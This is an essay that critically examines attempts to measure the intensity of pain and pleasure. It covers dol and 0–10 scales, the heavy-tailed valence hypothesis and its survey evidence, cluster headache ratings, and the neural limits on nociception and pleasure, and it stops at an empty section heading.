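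The top of a pain scale can shift even for one person. Before they had the dol scale, Hardy and colleagues rated pains from one to ten "plus", with ten as the worst pain the subject had ever felt. Subjects sometimes rated the hottest stimuli 11 or 12, because they realised they could feel more pain than they had imagined. On a scale capped at 10, all these pains would have received the same rating.

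Surveys of happiness and life satisfaction have the same problem. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot for the Happier Lives Institute, a charity research group, that tested how people interpret such scales. According to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's summary, most participants took the endpoints to be the most extreme states possible, either for any human or for themselves, while a substantial minority based them on their own past experience.

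Plant thinks the differences between people's endpoints are probably modest, because people everywhere share the same biology and see others fall in love or lose a parent. By contrast, a Dutch man and an Albanian man might mean different heights by "very tall" because Dutch men are taller on average. He also cites studies that checked whether people in different countries use the numbers alike by asking them to rate the same fictional lives. Correcting for the differences moved European countries' average life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. These are national averages for life satisfaction, though, so two individuals could still have very different ideas of the worst possible pain.

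Pain scales can use words instead of numbers, but the words still have to be spaced along the scale. The Gracely Box Scale has 13 descriptions, from "no sensation" to "extremely intense", spaced logarithmically to leave more room for weak sensations. In *Development of a computerized 2D rating scale for continuous and simultaneous evaluation* (Hoeppli, Thurston and colleagues, 2023), 32 people put the descriptions in order, and their rankings largely agreed with the original scale.

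The participants also matched the intensity of each description by how hard they squeezed a hand grip or how long they held down a button. They had first done the same for the lengths of lines on a screen, so the researchers could calibrate the squeezes against known lengths. This method doesn't depend on how people use numbers, provided that they squeeze for pain words in the same way as for lines. But it can't show whether "extremely intense" means the same pain to someone who has had a kidney stone and someone who hasn't.

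Alonso and Schuck-Paim (2021), in *Pain-Track*, object that numerical ratings are evenly spaced when nobody knows whether the steps feel equal. They sort pain by how much it disrupts a person's life, from "annoying" through "hurtful" and "disabling" to "excruciating", and record the time spent at each level. For the first hour after a leg fracture, they estimate an average of 6 minutes of excruciating pain, 42 of disabling pain and 12 of hurtful pain. They don't combine these into a total, because they don't know how many minutes of annoying pain equal one of excruciating pain. The top category starts at pain that would lead many people to choose death and has no upper limit, so the scale doesn't measure how much worse pain can get beyond that point.

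### How many levels people can name

People are better at comparing two sensations than at naming the level of one. The dol scale has 21 steps because its makers compared each pain with a standard they had just felt. When subjects had to rate a pain in dols, their ratings typically varied by about one dol in either direction. On a scale of 10.5 dols, they could therefore name about five levels without often confusing neighbouring ones. Experience did not make their ratings more accurate.

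People can name only about five levels of intensity, and adding more numbers to the scale doesn't solve this. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, participants used both an 11-point scale and one with 10,001 points. Individuals' answers varied between the two, although the averages agreed. The five-level limit affects how finely people can report intensity, not the range of intensity they can feel.

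### Whether people use the numbers evenly

Plant argues that people who want others to understand them would treat the steps on a 0–10 scale as equal. They can't ask everyone else what they mean by a 7, so they have to guess how most people use the scale. He compares this to Thomas Schelling's question about where to meet a stranger in New York without being able to communicate. Many of Schelling's students chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected others to choose it. Plant thinks equal steps are the obvious choice for a scale, since people already use them for height and weight, and that the obvious endpoints are the realistic limits of the feeling.

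The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that people might compress the two ends of the scale, so that a point there covers a larger difference in happiness than a point in the middle. Happiness has no logical maximum, so on an evenly spaced scale covering every possible level, ordinary events would barely change a person's score. In Plant's illustration, losing a job might move someone from 5.1 to 5.100002. Plant replies that nobody could guess how much another person had compressed the scale, so people who did this would fail to make themselves understood.

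He also offers three pieces of evidence that people do use scales evenly:

- **Height.** Participants rated their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". Their ratings rose in an almost straight line with their measured height, with a correlation of 0.8.
- **Words.** Participants placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and tended to space them about equally.
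- **Mood.** Participants reported their mood twice, a week apart. The reported changes were about the same size at every level of mood. If a 10 were really a thousand times as happy as a 7, and real moods varied by the same amount at every level, the changes reported near 10 should have looked a thousand times smaller.

We can't learn much about extremes from the height test, because human heights vary too little. Between 150 and 200 centimetres, a logarithm is nearly a straight line, so someone 175 centimetres tall is halfway along a linear scale and about 54% of the way along a logarithmic one. The word test shows that people space words evenly along a line of numbers, but the feelings those words describe might not be evenly spaced.

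The mood test assumes that happier people's actual moods vary by the same amount as everyone else's. If mood swings instead grow in proportion to happiness, so that a person twice as happy has swings twice as large, logarithmic reports would also show changes of equal size. Plant finds it intuitive that the real changes are the same size at every level of happiness, but the reported changes can't confirm this.

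Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that people may choose an even scale because it is easy to communicate, but doubt that it captures the range of their feelings. They add that people may not know how intensely they can feel until they have had extreme experiences. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, only 56% of participants said they used the scale evenly. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people might use a scale roughly evenly up to about 8 and compress everything above that.

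In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested directly how people use wellbeing scales and found that, on average, they use them a little unevenly. They then recalculated results from more than 80 published papers to see how much this mattered. With the amount of unevenness they considered plausible, about 20% of the results could change direction, so that something that seemed to raise wellbeing would seem to lower it. If the answers are treated only as a ranking, about 60% could.

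Ratios were much less reliable. Even with plausible unevenness in the scale, the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income could change by a factor of ten. Kaiser and Lepinteur used wellbeing surveys, though, which don't measure how people use the top of a pain scale during the worst pain of their lives.

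## The hypothesis that pleasure and pain are heavy-tailed

If people squeeze their strongest feelings into the top of a 0–10 scale, the worst pain could be far more than ten times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued that it is in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*. He contrasted a "Normal World" with a "Lognormal World". In the first, the intensity of experiences follows a bell curve, so extremes are rare and not very far from the average. In the second, the logarithm of intensity follows a bell curve, which makes intensity itself heavy-tailed. Quantities tend to be lognormal when their causes multiply, as when three causes that each double a pain make it eight times as strong.

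Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy later developed this into the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, which holds that feelings span a hundredfold range of intensity and that extremes are common enough to matter. They contrast it with "constrained valence", under which the most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or any stronger ones are too rare to matter in practice. Neither hypothesis covers a range in between, such as thirtyfold.

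A wide range of intensities doesn't imply a heavy tail. Intensities spread evenly between 1 and 100 would have a hundredfold range but no heavy tail. The factor of 100 also depends on the mildest experience as much as on the worst. Suppose someone's worst pain is 10 and the mildest she can notice is 1. If she became sensitive enough to notice a pain of 0.1, her worst pain would be 100 times her mildest, but it wouldn't hurt any more than before.

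### Five predictions

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy list five ways in which surveys could tell the two views apart:

1. People who have had both mild and extreme experiences should say that the strongest was more than 100 times as intense as the mildest.
2. The ratio of an intense experience to an average one should be larger than the ratio of an average one to a mild one.
3. People's most extreme experience should be much more intense than their second most extreme.
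4. A heavy-tailed distribution should fit people's experiences better than a bell curve.
5. People should describe a very wide span when asked about the mildest and most intense experiences they can imagine.

They tested only the gap between the top two experiences and the fit of the distribution. They chose the top two because people recall specific extreme events more easily than an "average" one.

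They mistakenly claim that the ratio between the top two experiences will be much larger on a long scale than on a short one, whatever the distribution. If someone draws ten experiences uniformly at random from a scale of 1 to 10, the strongest is on average about 11% more intense than the second strongest. If the scale runs from 1 to a million, the figure is 12.5%. A big gap at the top is therefore evidence that a few experiences lie far beyond the rest, but not much evidence that the scale is long.

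### The survey

Gómez-Emilsson ran the survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid $1.75 per response. He received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't trying. The remaining 97 people were aged 21 to 64. The 2023 paper describes them as highly educated because most had a "master's qualification", but this isn't a degree. Gómez-Emilsson explains in his original essay that "Masters" is a badge for Mechanical Turk workers with a good track record.

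Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences and wrote a short account of the top one in each list. They then scored the experiences on a slider from 0 to 10 that allowed one decimal place and had descriptions at points along the scale. An 8, for example, meant a pain so intense that it was hard to think of anything else. Finally, they typed in how many times worse their most painful experience was than their second most painful, and answered a similar question about pleasure.

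Gómez-Emilsson and Percy analysed two samples of these ratios. For the larger sample, they dropped one answer about pain and one about pleasure that they couldn't convert to a number, such as "much worse". They also dropped five pain ratios and one pleasure ratio of 100 or more. For the stricter sample, they also dropped ratios of zero, ratios between zero and one, and answers of "one times" from people who had given the two experiences clearly different scores.

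| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the larger sample | 91 | 95 |
| Median ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.2–5.0 | 1.1–3.0 |
| Answers in the stricter sample | 77 | 77 |
| Median ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle half of the ratios | 1.5–5.0 | 1.5–3.5 |
| Largest ratio | 50 | 99 |

So at least half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Their slider scores implied a much smaller ratio. The median scores for the two worst pains were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy then excluded another 12 or 13 people who had scored their second most intense experience above their most intense. They found that 86% of the remaining respondents for pain, and 88% for pleasure, stated a larger ratio than their scores implied.

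This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. If someone gives her second-worst pain an 8, her scores can't imply a ratio above 1.25, because the slider stops at 10. People also tend to think in round multiples, and few would type "1.2 times worse". If she typed "twice" instead, she would report a higher ratio than her scores imply. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend giving examples in future surveys so that people feel able to report small differences.

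The question confused some people. The comparison with the slider left out about a third of the 97 genuine respondents, counting everyone removed at any stage. The wording may have been part of the cause. The 2019 essay quotes the pleasure question as asking how many times better the *second* most pleasant experience was than the first. If respondents saw that version, 0.5 was a sensible answer that meant "half as good". Seven people gave an answer between zero and one for pleasure, and three did for pain. An answer of 0.5 counts as a ratio of 1.5 in the larger sample, which would understate the gap if these people meant "half as good".

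It is also unclear what the respondents were comparing. They weren't told whether to consider the best minute of their lives or the best month, or whether pain had to be physical. The most common pains were the death of a father (19 mentions), childbirth (16) and the death of a grandmother (13), and the most common pleasures were falling in love (42) and the birth of a child (41). Someone who says that losing her father was five times worse than breaking her arm may mean that it hurt for longer or mattered more, rather than that any moment of grief was five times as intense as the fracture.

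Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think their design was biased against their hypothesis. They asked for scores first, which could have pushed people towards smaller ratios, consistent with those scores, and they dropped the largest answers. But they acknowledge that other biases favour the hypothesis. People may exaggerate, and someone may remember her worst experience clearly but pick the second worst almost at random from the next dozen, which would make the gap between them look too large.

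### From "twice as intense" to a hundredfold range

The pilot asked nobody about mild experiences, so Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had to extrapolate. If each experience is $r$ times as intense as the one below it, the number of steps needed to cover a factor of 100 is

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}.$$

With $r=2$, this gives 6.6 steps. They say "around six", which would only reach 64. With $r=1.5$, it gives 11.4 steps, but they say 10. For ratios between 1.1 and 1.2, they say about 30, but the correct figures are 48 steps at 1.1 and 25 at 1.2. These errors are small and wouldn't undermine the argument if it were otherwise sound.

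The bigger problem is that it assumes every gap down the scale is as large as the gap at the top. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the top gap is usually the largest. In the Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes, the average gap between first and second place on a logarithmic scale is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. If the top gap is typically a doubling, the strongest of ten experiences is only about 7 times as intense as the weakest, and it takes more than 400 experiences to span a factor of 100.

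People have many more than 400 experiences, so the hypothesis could still be true, but only if mild experiences follow the same pattern as extreme ones, which the survey didn't test. The survey did ask people to compare their second and third most extreme experiences, which could have shown whether the gaps shrink. But Gómez-Emilsson discarded the answers about pain because he had mistakenly written "better" instead of "worse", and the 2023 paper doesn't report the answers about pleasure.

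### Simulating the two worlds

The 2019 essay includes a simulation of 100 people aged 45, each of whom had lived about 17,000 days. Gómez-Emilsson drew the pain of each day from a lognormal distribution and divided each person's worst day by the second worst. The results resembled the survey's. When he used a bell curve instead, the highest ratio was about 1.3.

However, his lognormal settings imply that a person's worst day is typically more than a hundred million times as painful as the median day. The simulation matches the survey only with a range far wider than the one he and Percy later defended.

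In the 2023 paper, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated 1,000 people with 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each. They drew the experiences from either a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 or a lognormal distribution with the same settings, then divided each person's strongest experience by the second strongest. They rescaled the survey ratios and both sets of simulated ratios to run from 0 to 1 and plotted them together. The lognormal results were closer to the survey at nearly every point, especially with 1,000 experiences.

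Rescaling removes information about the size of the ratios. If the largest ratio in one simulation is 1.2 and the largest in another is 50, both become 1. The comparison can therefore show that the survey ratios include many small values and a few large ones, but not that the range of feeling is wide. The table gives approximate median ratios before rescaling, calculated from the same settings and assuming that the lognormal's standard deviation applies to the logarithm, as it does in most statistical software.

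| Experiences per person | Median ratio, bell curve | Median ratio, lognormal | Strongest experience relative to a typical one, if the lognormal is widened until the median ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.5 | 12 times |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 600 times |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 40,000 times |

Neither distribution produces the survey's median ratio of 2 with these settings. A wider lognormal can, but the range of intensities it implies depends on how many experiences people search through when they choose their top two, which is unknown. If they search through about ten, a fairly modest range fits the survey. If they search through a thousand, the strongest experience would have to be tens of thousands of times as intense as a typical one. That is hard to believe, which makes it more likely that many people who wrote "2" didn't mean exactly twice as intense.

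The shape of the rescaled survey curve also depends heavily on one person's answer. The largest pleasure ratio was 99, just under the cut-off of 100. Setting it to 1 on the new scale pushed a ratio of 2 down to about 0.01 and three quarters of all answers below 0.03. The curve would have the same shape if most people gave small numbers and one person exaggerated wildly.

The bell curve was also at a disadvantage because it was given a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every experience then falls between 2 and 8, so none can be many times as intense as another. If most experiences are close to neutral, a mean near zero makes more sense. With a mean of zero and ten experiences per person, the bell curve gives a median ratio of about 1.4, close to the lognormal's 1.5. Gómez-Emilsson conceded in a footnote to the 2019 essay that a bell curve with suitable parameters might produce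 large ratios.

### Scales for headaches and stings

Gómez-Emilsson also relied on people who had built scales for particular pains. Patients use the KIP scale to rate cluster headaches, which are attacks of severe pain behind one eye. The scale describes each level partly by what the patient does. At 4 she wants to be left alone, at 7 she can't sleep, and at 10 she screams, bangs her head and may feel suicidal.

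If the rule that a KIP 10 is ten times as intense as a KIP 5 holds along the whole scale, with each point multiplying intensity by the same factor, a KIP 10 is about 63 times as intense as a KIP 1, which is short of 100 times. The rule appears in the patient organisation Clusterbusters' instructions for keeping a headache diary, in which patients multiply the intensity of an attack by its duration. It is a convention that may reflect patients' experience, but nobody derived it from measurements.

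Schmidt's four-point sting index, based on the stings of more than 80 species, implies a wider range. Schmidt said informally in an interview that each point represents a tenfold increase in pain, so a 4 would be 1,000 times as painful as a 1.

In the same interview, he said that screaming after a tarantula hawk sting, one of the worst on his index, might bring the pain down to a 3 for as long as the person can keep screaming. If we took both remarks literally, screaming would remove nine tenths of the pain. He was more likely using the numbers loosely.

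### Bursts of activity in the brain

Another argument comes from neuroscience. Brain activity sometimes spreads from cell to cell in bursts called neuronal avalanches. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite recordings from macaque monkeys in which the sizes of these bursts were heavy-tailed. If larger bursts produce more intense feelings, the intensity of feelings might be heavy-tailed too.

The argument assumes that heavy-tailed brain activity makes experience heavy-tailed. Its proponents acknowledge that other researchers dispute the findings about heavy tails, and they offer no evidence that larger bursts of activity feel better or worse. If heavy-tailed brain activity were enough to make experience heavy-tailed, the same reasoning would imply that how warm a bath feels is heavy-tailed too. Brain recordings from people rating their pain could test the link by showing whether the bursts grow in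 proportion to the pain or much faster.

They also point out that most people have never been tortured or taken heroin but would expect either to be extremely intense. This is a good reason to think that ordinary lives don't reach the ends of the human range, but it doesn't show how far away the ends are.

### Cluster headaches compared with other pains

The largest body of evidence about an extreme pain comes from Burish, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*. They surveyed 1,604 patients online and asked them to rate their cluster headaches and any other severe pains they had experienced from 0 to 10. Parra-Hinojosa (2024), in *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, gives the average ratings:

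| Condition | Patients who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 1,604 | 9.7 |
| Labour | 308 | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 30 | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 239 | 6.9 |
| Gallstones | 111 | 6.3 |
| Gunshot wound | 25 | 6.0 |
| Migraine | 663 | 5.4 |
| Broken bone | 868 | 5.2 |

In this survey, the same people rated both cluster headaches and migraines, so differences in what people mean by 10 matter much less. Of the 506 patients who had had both and rated their cluster headaches at 10, none rated migraine at 10 and only eight rated it 9 or higher. This is strong evidence that cluster headaches are more painful than migraines for people who get both.

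The ratings are weaker evidence about how much worse cluster headaches are than labour. At face value, cluster headaches are only about 1.3 times as painful. Parra-Hinojosa thinks the scale understates the real difference, because 72% of patients chose 10, the maximum. He compares this to university students averaging 97 out of 100 on a primary school test, when their ability is far above what the test can measure.

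However, we would also expect patients' scores to cluster at 10 if they defined 10 as their own worst pain. Someone whose worst pain is a cluster headache would then rate it 10 whether it was 1.4 times or 100 times as bad as labour. Asking these patients how many times worse one pain was than another would be more informative, although they might exaggerate there too.

Memory affects the ratings as well. Patients who rate the condition as a whole are probably thinking of their worst attacks. In a diary study by Snoer and colleagues, which Parra-Hinojosa summarises, 57 patients rated 500 attacks as they happened. The median was 7.3 for treated attacks and 7.0 for untreated ones, which may be lower partly because patients don't bother to treat mild attacks. In another diary study, 42 patients each recorded one typical untreated attack, and the average rating was 9.2. The survey also didn't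 ask whether the women who rated labour had received an epidural.

### A scale with a kink near the top

Plant's evidence that people use 0–10 scales evenly seems to count against the heavy-tailed hypothesis. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also discuss Kaiser and Oswald's finding that people's likelihood of changing their job, home or partner rises roughly linearly with their dissatisfaction. They reply that satisfaction may have a narrower range than pleasure and pain, and that there is no reason to expect action to rise evenly with feeling.

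Their compromise is a "kinked" scale, which people use evenly up to about 8 or 9 and compress above that. They suggest that people first use up most of the scale on everyday differences, then have to squeeze extreme experiences into the little room left, like a child counting to ten who adds nine and a half and nine and three quarters to get more time.

They also see it as a sign of crowding that 81% of respondents used a decimal for at least one of their four scores. But the slider moved in tenths, so someone who dragged it carelessly would land on a decimal about nine times out of ten.

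The compromise is plausible, but the pilot supports only a modest kink. The median scores for the second-worst and worst pains were 8.0 and 9.6, and the median stated ratio between them was 2. If the scale is linear up to 8, so that an 8 is eight times as intense as a 1, then a 9.6 is about 16 times as intense as a 1. That is more than the constrained view allows, but far below 100. A factor of 100 would require comparing the worst pain with one that scores only 0.16.

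Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are inconsistent about the size of the kink. They advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would survive if the step from 8 to 10 were as large as the step from 0 to 8, which would put a 10 at 16. In their conclusion, they claim that a 10 is at least ten times as intense as an 8, which would put it at 80 or more. The smaller kink fits their data better, while the larger one depends on the assumption that people have rarely, if ever, felt the extremes and don't know how intense they are.

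### What the hypothesis changes in practice

In *Review of Log Scales*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) judged the general picture in his own essay "roughly correct" but thought the exact numbers needed more work, including a wider range of interviews, better statistics and laboratory experiments. He also argued that pain soon becomes enormous if each just-noticeable difference multiplies it by a constant. However, counting these differences can't show whether each one multiplies the pain.

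He also claimed that the survey data were "vastly more consistent" with Lognormal World, which he took to predict, among other things, that people who have had the same two experiences should usually agree about which was better or worse, and that these rankings should be consistent. In the 2019 essay, after he removed the patterns created by his own method, only three sets of three painful experiences were left to check, and one of them was inconsistent. He concluded then that he didn't have enough data. Consistent rankings wouldn't distinguish the two worlds anyway, since people could agree on an order whether the gaps were large or small.

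Parra-Hinojosa assumes the hypothesis without testing it, but the study helps show how much would follow from it. According to the 2019 essay, most suffering is concentrated in a small share of experiences. For that to be true, extreme pain must be intense enough to make up for being rare and brief. For example, one hour at intensity 1,000 adds up to 1,000, while half an hour a day at intensity 1 for fifty years adds up to about 9,000.

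Parra-Hinojosa estimates that about 3 million adults have cluster headaches in a given year, compared with more than a billion people with migraine. In his main example, cluster headaches cause more total suffering than migraine only if each extra point on the pain scale makes pain about six times as bad, so that a 7 is 0.005 times as bad as a 10. If a 10 were a hundred times as bad as a 1, and each point multiplied pain by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.7. When he ignores all pain below 7, cluster headaches cause more total suffering with a factor of about 1.8.

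## What limits pain and pleasure in the human nervous system

A nerve cell, or neuron, can fire only so many times a second, and a brain has only so many neurons. If feelings get stronger as neurons fire faster, human pain and pleasure should have a ceiling, however people rate them. Electrical recordings don't depend on those ratings, so they might locate the ceiling better than a survey could. But electrodes measure only firing, and it is hard to say how firing relates to feeling.

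### Pain in the skin

Pain from an injury usually begins in nociceptors, nerve fibres that respond to damage or to stimuli strong enough to threaten it. A fibres have an insulating coat and conduct impulses at tens of metres per second, while C fibres have no coat and conduct at about one metre per second. This difference in speed is why a stubbed toe hurts sharply at once and then aches. Every impulse in a fibre is about the same size, so a fibre can signal a stronger stimulus only by firing more often.

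After each impulse, a fibre's sodium channels, the pores that generate it, need a moment to recover. If this refractory period lasts $t_r$, the firing rate can't exceed $1/t_r$, so a fibre that needs two milliseconds can't fire more than 500 times a second. Injury can raise this maximum. *The neuronal potassium current IA is a potential target for pain* reports that inflammation sped up recovery in small and medium-sized sensory neurons, which probably lets them fire faster. C fibres also conduct more slowly when they fire repeatedly, which spreads out the impulses that reach the spinal cord. *Inflammatory Pain Reduces C Fiber Activity-Dependent Slowing in a Sex-Dependent Manner* reports that inflammation reduces this slowing.

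Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, measured how nociceptor firing rises with force. They recorded from a nerve in volunteers' arms with a fine electrode while a robot pressed a flat tip one millimetre wide into the skin. Firing rose in a straight line with force and showed no sign of levelling off up to the strongest force tested, 1,000 millinewtons, or about the weight of 100 grams. It rose about five times as steeply in A fibres as in C fibres, though they tested only three fibres of each kind.

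In *An ultrafast system for signaling mechanical pain in human skin*, Nagi, Marshall and colleagues (2019) pressed nylon filaments against volunteers' skin with forces of up to 3,000 millinewtons. The average peak firing rate of nine A fibres was highest at the strongest force, and it had a correlation of 0.89 with volunteers' average pain ratings. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because any two things that increase with force would correlate strongly across eight levels of force. It is more informative when compared with the result for a common type of touch fibre, whose firing levelled off as the force increased and didn't track pain.

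The straight line may not hold in general. In *Human Foot Outperforms the Hand in Mechanical Pain Discrimination*, Ng, Lafee and colleagues (2024) fitted the firing of 40 nociceptors to the logarithm of force. Each tenfold increase in force added about 12 impulses per second in A fibres and 8 in C fibres. Doubling the force would double the firing on a straight line through zero, but on this curve it would add fewer than four impulses per second in an A fibre. Their sample was much larger than the robot experiment's, but their filaments had different tips for different forces, while the robot's tip was always the same. Neither experiment found the point where nociceptors stop responding to more force.

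A stronger stimulus or a larger injury also activates more fibres. Some C fibres barely respond to pressure until chemicals in damaged tissue make them sensitive. In *Encoding of burning pain from capsaicin-treated human skin*, an injection of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, activated 17 of 20 such fibres. They fired for a median of 170 seconds, about as long as the pain lasted, while ordinary C fibres fired for 8 seconds. Afterwards, 8 of the 17 responded to pressure. A large burn can therefore activate far more fibres than heating a small patch of skin, as Hardy and colleagues did.

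Nagi and colleagues also stimulated single A fibres through the recording electrode. At 30 pulses per second, one volunteer rated the pain at 80 out of 100, while another rated it at only 20. In a third, the pain grew as the researchers raised the frequency to 300 pulses per second. A rating of 80 from one fibre is odd, because a serious injury activates thousands. Either most of the range of pain intensity lies in the scale's last 20 points, or the volunteer was rating how sharp a tiny pinprick felt rather than how bad it was.

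The relation between firing and pain is even less simple for C fibres. *C nociceptor activity in human nerve* (Van Hees and Gybels, 1981) reports recordings from more than a hundred of them in conscious people. The fibres rarely averaged more than two impulses per second even when heat was strongly painful, yet they could exceed ten per second without causing pain. A C fibre may therefore fire far below its maximum during severe pain, and whether its firing hurts depends on the activity of other fibres and on processing in the spinal cord.

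### Amplification in the spinal cord

The spinal cord can increase pain even when the input stays the same. When C fibres fire repeatedly, some spinal neurons respond more strongly each time, an effect called wind-up. Researchers test for the corresponding effect on pain by applying brief, identical pulses of heat. *Immediate effects of spinal manipulation on thermal pain sensitivity* describes one such test, in which volunteers receive ten pulses about three seconds apart and rate the first, third and fifth.

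Koltzenburg and Handwerker (1994), in *Differential ability of human cutaneous nociceptors to signal mechanical pain*, produced pain by shooting a light metal cylinder at the back of volunteers' hands. Impacts in quicker succession hurt more, although the C fibres fired fewer impulses, so the extra pain must have arisen further along the pathway. *Peripheral coding of tonic mechanical cutaneous pain* found a similar mismatch under constant pressure, with firing declining in rats' nociceptors while pain built up in human volunteers. That comparison crosses species, but when Bouchatta and colleagues stimulated a single A fibre steadily, once per second, the same person's pain also intensified.

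Central sensitization is a longer-lasting increase in the responsiveness of neurons in the spinal cord and brain. *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization* reports that prolonged activation of A nociceptors produced central sensitization in mice, along with greater sensitivity to pressure. People notice the effect when the uninjured skin around a burn becomes sore. *Neural Mechanisms of Hyperalgesia After Tissue Injury* distinguishes this soreness from soreness in the burn itself, where the nerve fibres in the skin have become more sensitive.

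Wind-up and sensitization clearly make a given stimulus hurt more, but it is less clear that they raise the worst possible pain, because spinal neurons have a maximum firing rate. *Periaqueductal grey cyclooxygenase-dependent facilitation of C-nociceptive drive and encoding* recorded from 27 such neurons in rats. They fired an average of 40 impulses per second when painful heat activated A fibres and 22 when it activated C fibres, and the fastest reached 78. These are responses to particular stimuli, so they may be well below the neurons' maximum.

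### How the brain turns pain up and down

The brain also controls how much of the signal gets through. Pathways from the midbrain to the spinal cord can suppress pain, partly by releasing opioids, the body's own versions of morphine. This descending inhibition helps explain why athletes sometimes notice an injury only after the match. The midbrain can also amplify pain signals, as it did with the input from C fibres in the rat study.

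If descending inhibition gets stronger as pain gets worse, it keeps pain below what the rest of the system could produce. An otherwise identical brain without it might suffer more. Experiments on healthy volunteers measure pain with this inhibition in place, so the highest pain they record may not be the highest that human nerves can produce.

Severe pain can make a person faint by slowing the heart and lowering blood pressure until the brain gets too little blood to maintain consciousness. Fainting ends an episode of pain, but it doesn't happen reliably at any particular intensity. Some people faint at the sight of a needle, while patients with the worst cluster headaches remain awake. Circulatory shock after a serious injury can also cloud consciousness, but it usually results from loss of blood or fluid, so it can happen at almost any level of pain.

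### Pleasure, wanting and liking

Pleasure is harder to trace than pain because no nerve fibres clearly produce it as reliably as nociceptors produce pain, so researchers have to begin in the brain. Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues use these reactions to measure "liking", the pleasure itself.

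Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe a few small "hedonic hotspots" where opioids increase liking. Two of them are in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, reward regions deep in the brain. In most of the surrounding tissue, the same drugs only make the animal seek the reward more. Opioids in either of these two raise liking above normal only if both hotspots take part. Pleasure could therefore stop rising when one hotspot reaches its limit, even if the other could go further.

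Damage to part of the ventral pallidum can make rats react to sweet tastes as if they were unpleasant. Even in healthy animals, activity in a region that normally produces pleasure can become aversive if the animal feels threatened or is sated. The firing rate of these neurons doesn't by itself determine how good the animal feels, or even whether it feels good.

It is also hard to tell how much these effects change pleasure. If a drug doubles the number of times a rat licks its lips, the rat might be enjoying the sugar twice as much, or lip-licking might be an easy response that increases much faster than pleasure. People's ratings have the same weakness, but researchers can ask people what their ratings mean.

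"Wanting" is the pull towards a reward, and it depends strongly on the chemical messenger dopamine. Researchers can raise or lower it while leaving liking more or less unchanged. So a person might crave a drug intensely but barely enjoy it, which is another problem for measuring pleasure by what people would give up for it. An animal that presses a lever until it is exhausted may likewise want the reward without feeling bliss, and so may people with electrodes in their brains.

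### The brain's energy budget

Neurons use energy to fire because sodium ions flow in during each impulse, and pumps in the membrane then have to push them out. Passing the signal on to other neurons uses more energy. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so its neurons can't all fire quickly at once.

Suppose the brain can sustain an average of one impulse per neuron per second. If active neurons fired 50 times a second and the others were silent, only 2% could be active at any moment. A higher average would allow more, but as long as the sustainable average is far below a neuron's maximum firing rate, most neurons have to be fairly quiet most of the time.

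Whether the brain's energy budget limits the intensity of a feeling depends on how many neurons the feeling needs. On the same assumption, ten million neurons firing 50 times a second would use less than 1% of the budget of a brain with 86 billion neurons. If agony depended on a circuit of that size, the brain would have enough energy to make the circuit several times as active or as large. If agony instead required intense activity across most of the brain, it would already be close to the limit. Hedonic hotspots probably use little energy, since they are tiny. The energy budget therefore constrains the brain, but without a theory of which neurons matter, we can't infer much from it about the intensity of pleasure.

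### Normalization

Many neurons adjust their responses according to how active their neighbours are. Neuroscientists call this normalization and have studied it most thoroughly in vision, where it lets the same cells work in dim and bright scenes. A simple version is

$$R=R_{\max}\,\frac{x}{\sigma+x+y}$$

where $x$ is the strength of a neuron's own input, $y$ is the combined input to its neighbours, $R_{\max}$ is its highest response and $\sigma$ sets how strong an input has to be before the response begins to level off. The table uses $R_{\max}=100$ and $\sigma=10$, except in the third column, where $\sigma$ is 1.

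| Strength of input | Response with no competition | Response if the neuron becomes more sensitive | Response with a competing input of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 8 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 99.9 | 90 |

An input a hundred times stronger only about doubles the response, from 50 to 99. The third column shows how sensitization could make mild pains much worse but leave the worst pain almost unchanged. The last column shows how a second strong input can mask the first, as when someone bites their lip to distract themselves from an injection.

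If the neurons behind pain and pleasure normalize like this, the intensity of feeling may depend on how active they are relative to their maximum. The essayist Brian Tomasik has suggested that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain, because they would be a large share of the total. Rethink Priorities found little evidence that pain depends on this share, or that small brains are more likely to have a large share firing. If pain does depend on the share, having more pain neurons wouldn't by itself make a larger brain's pain more intense, as it would if pain depended on the total number firing.

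### Reading pain from the brain

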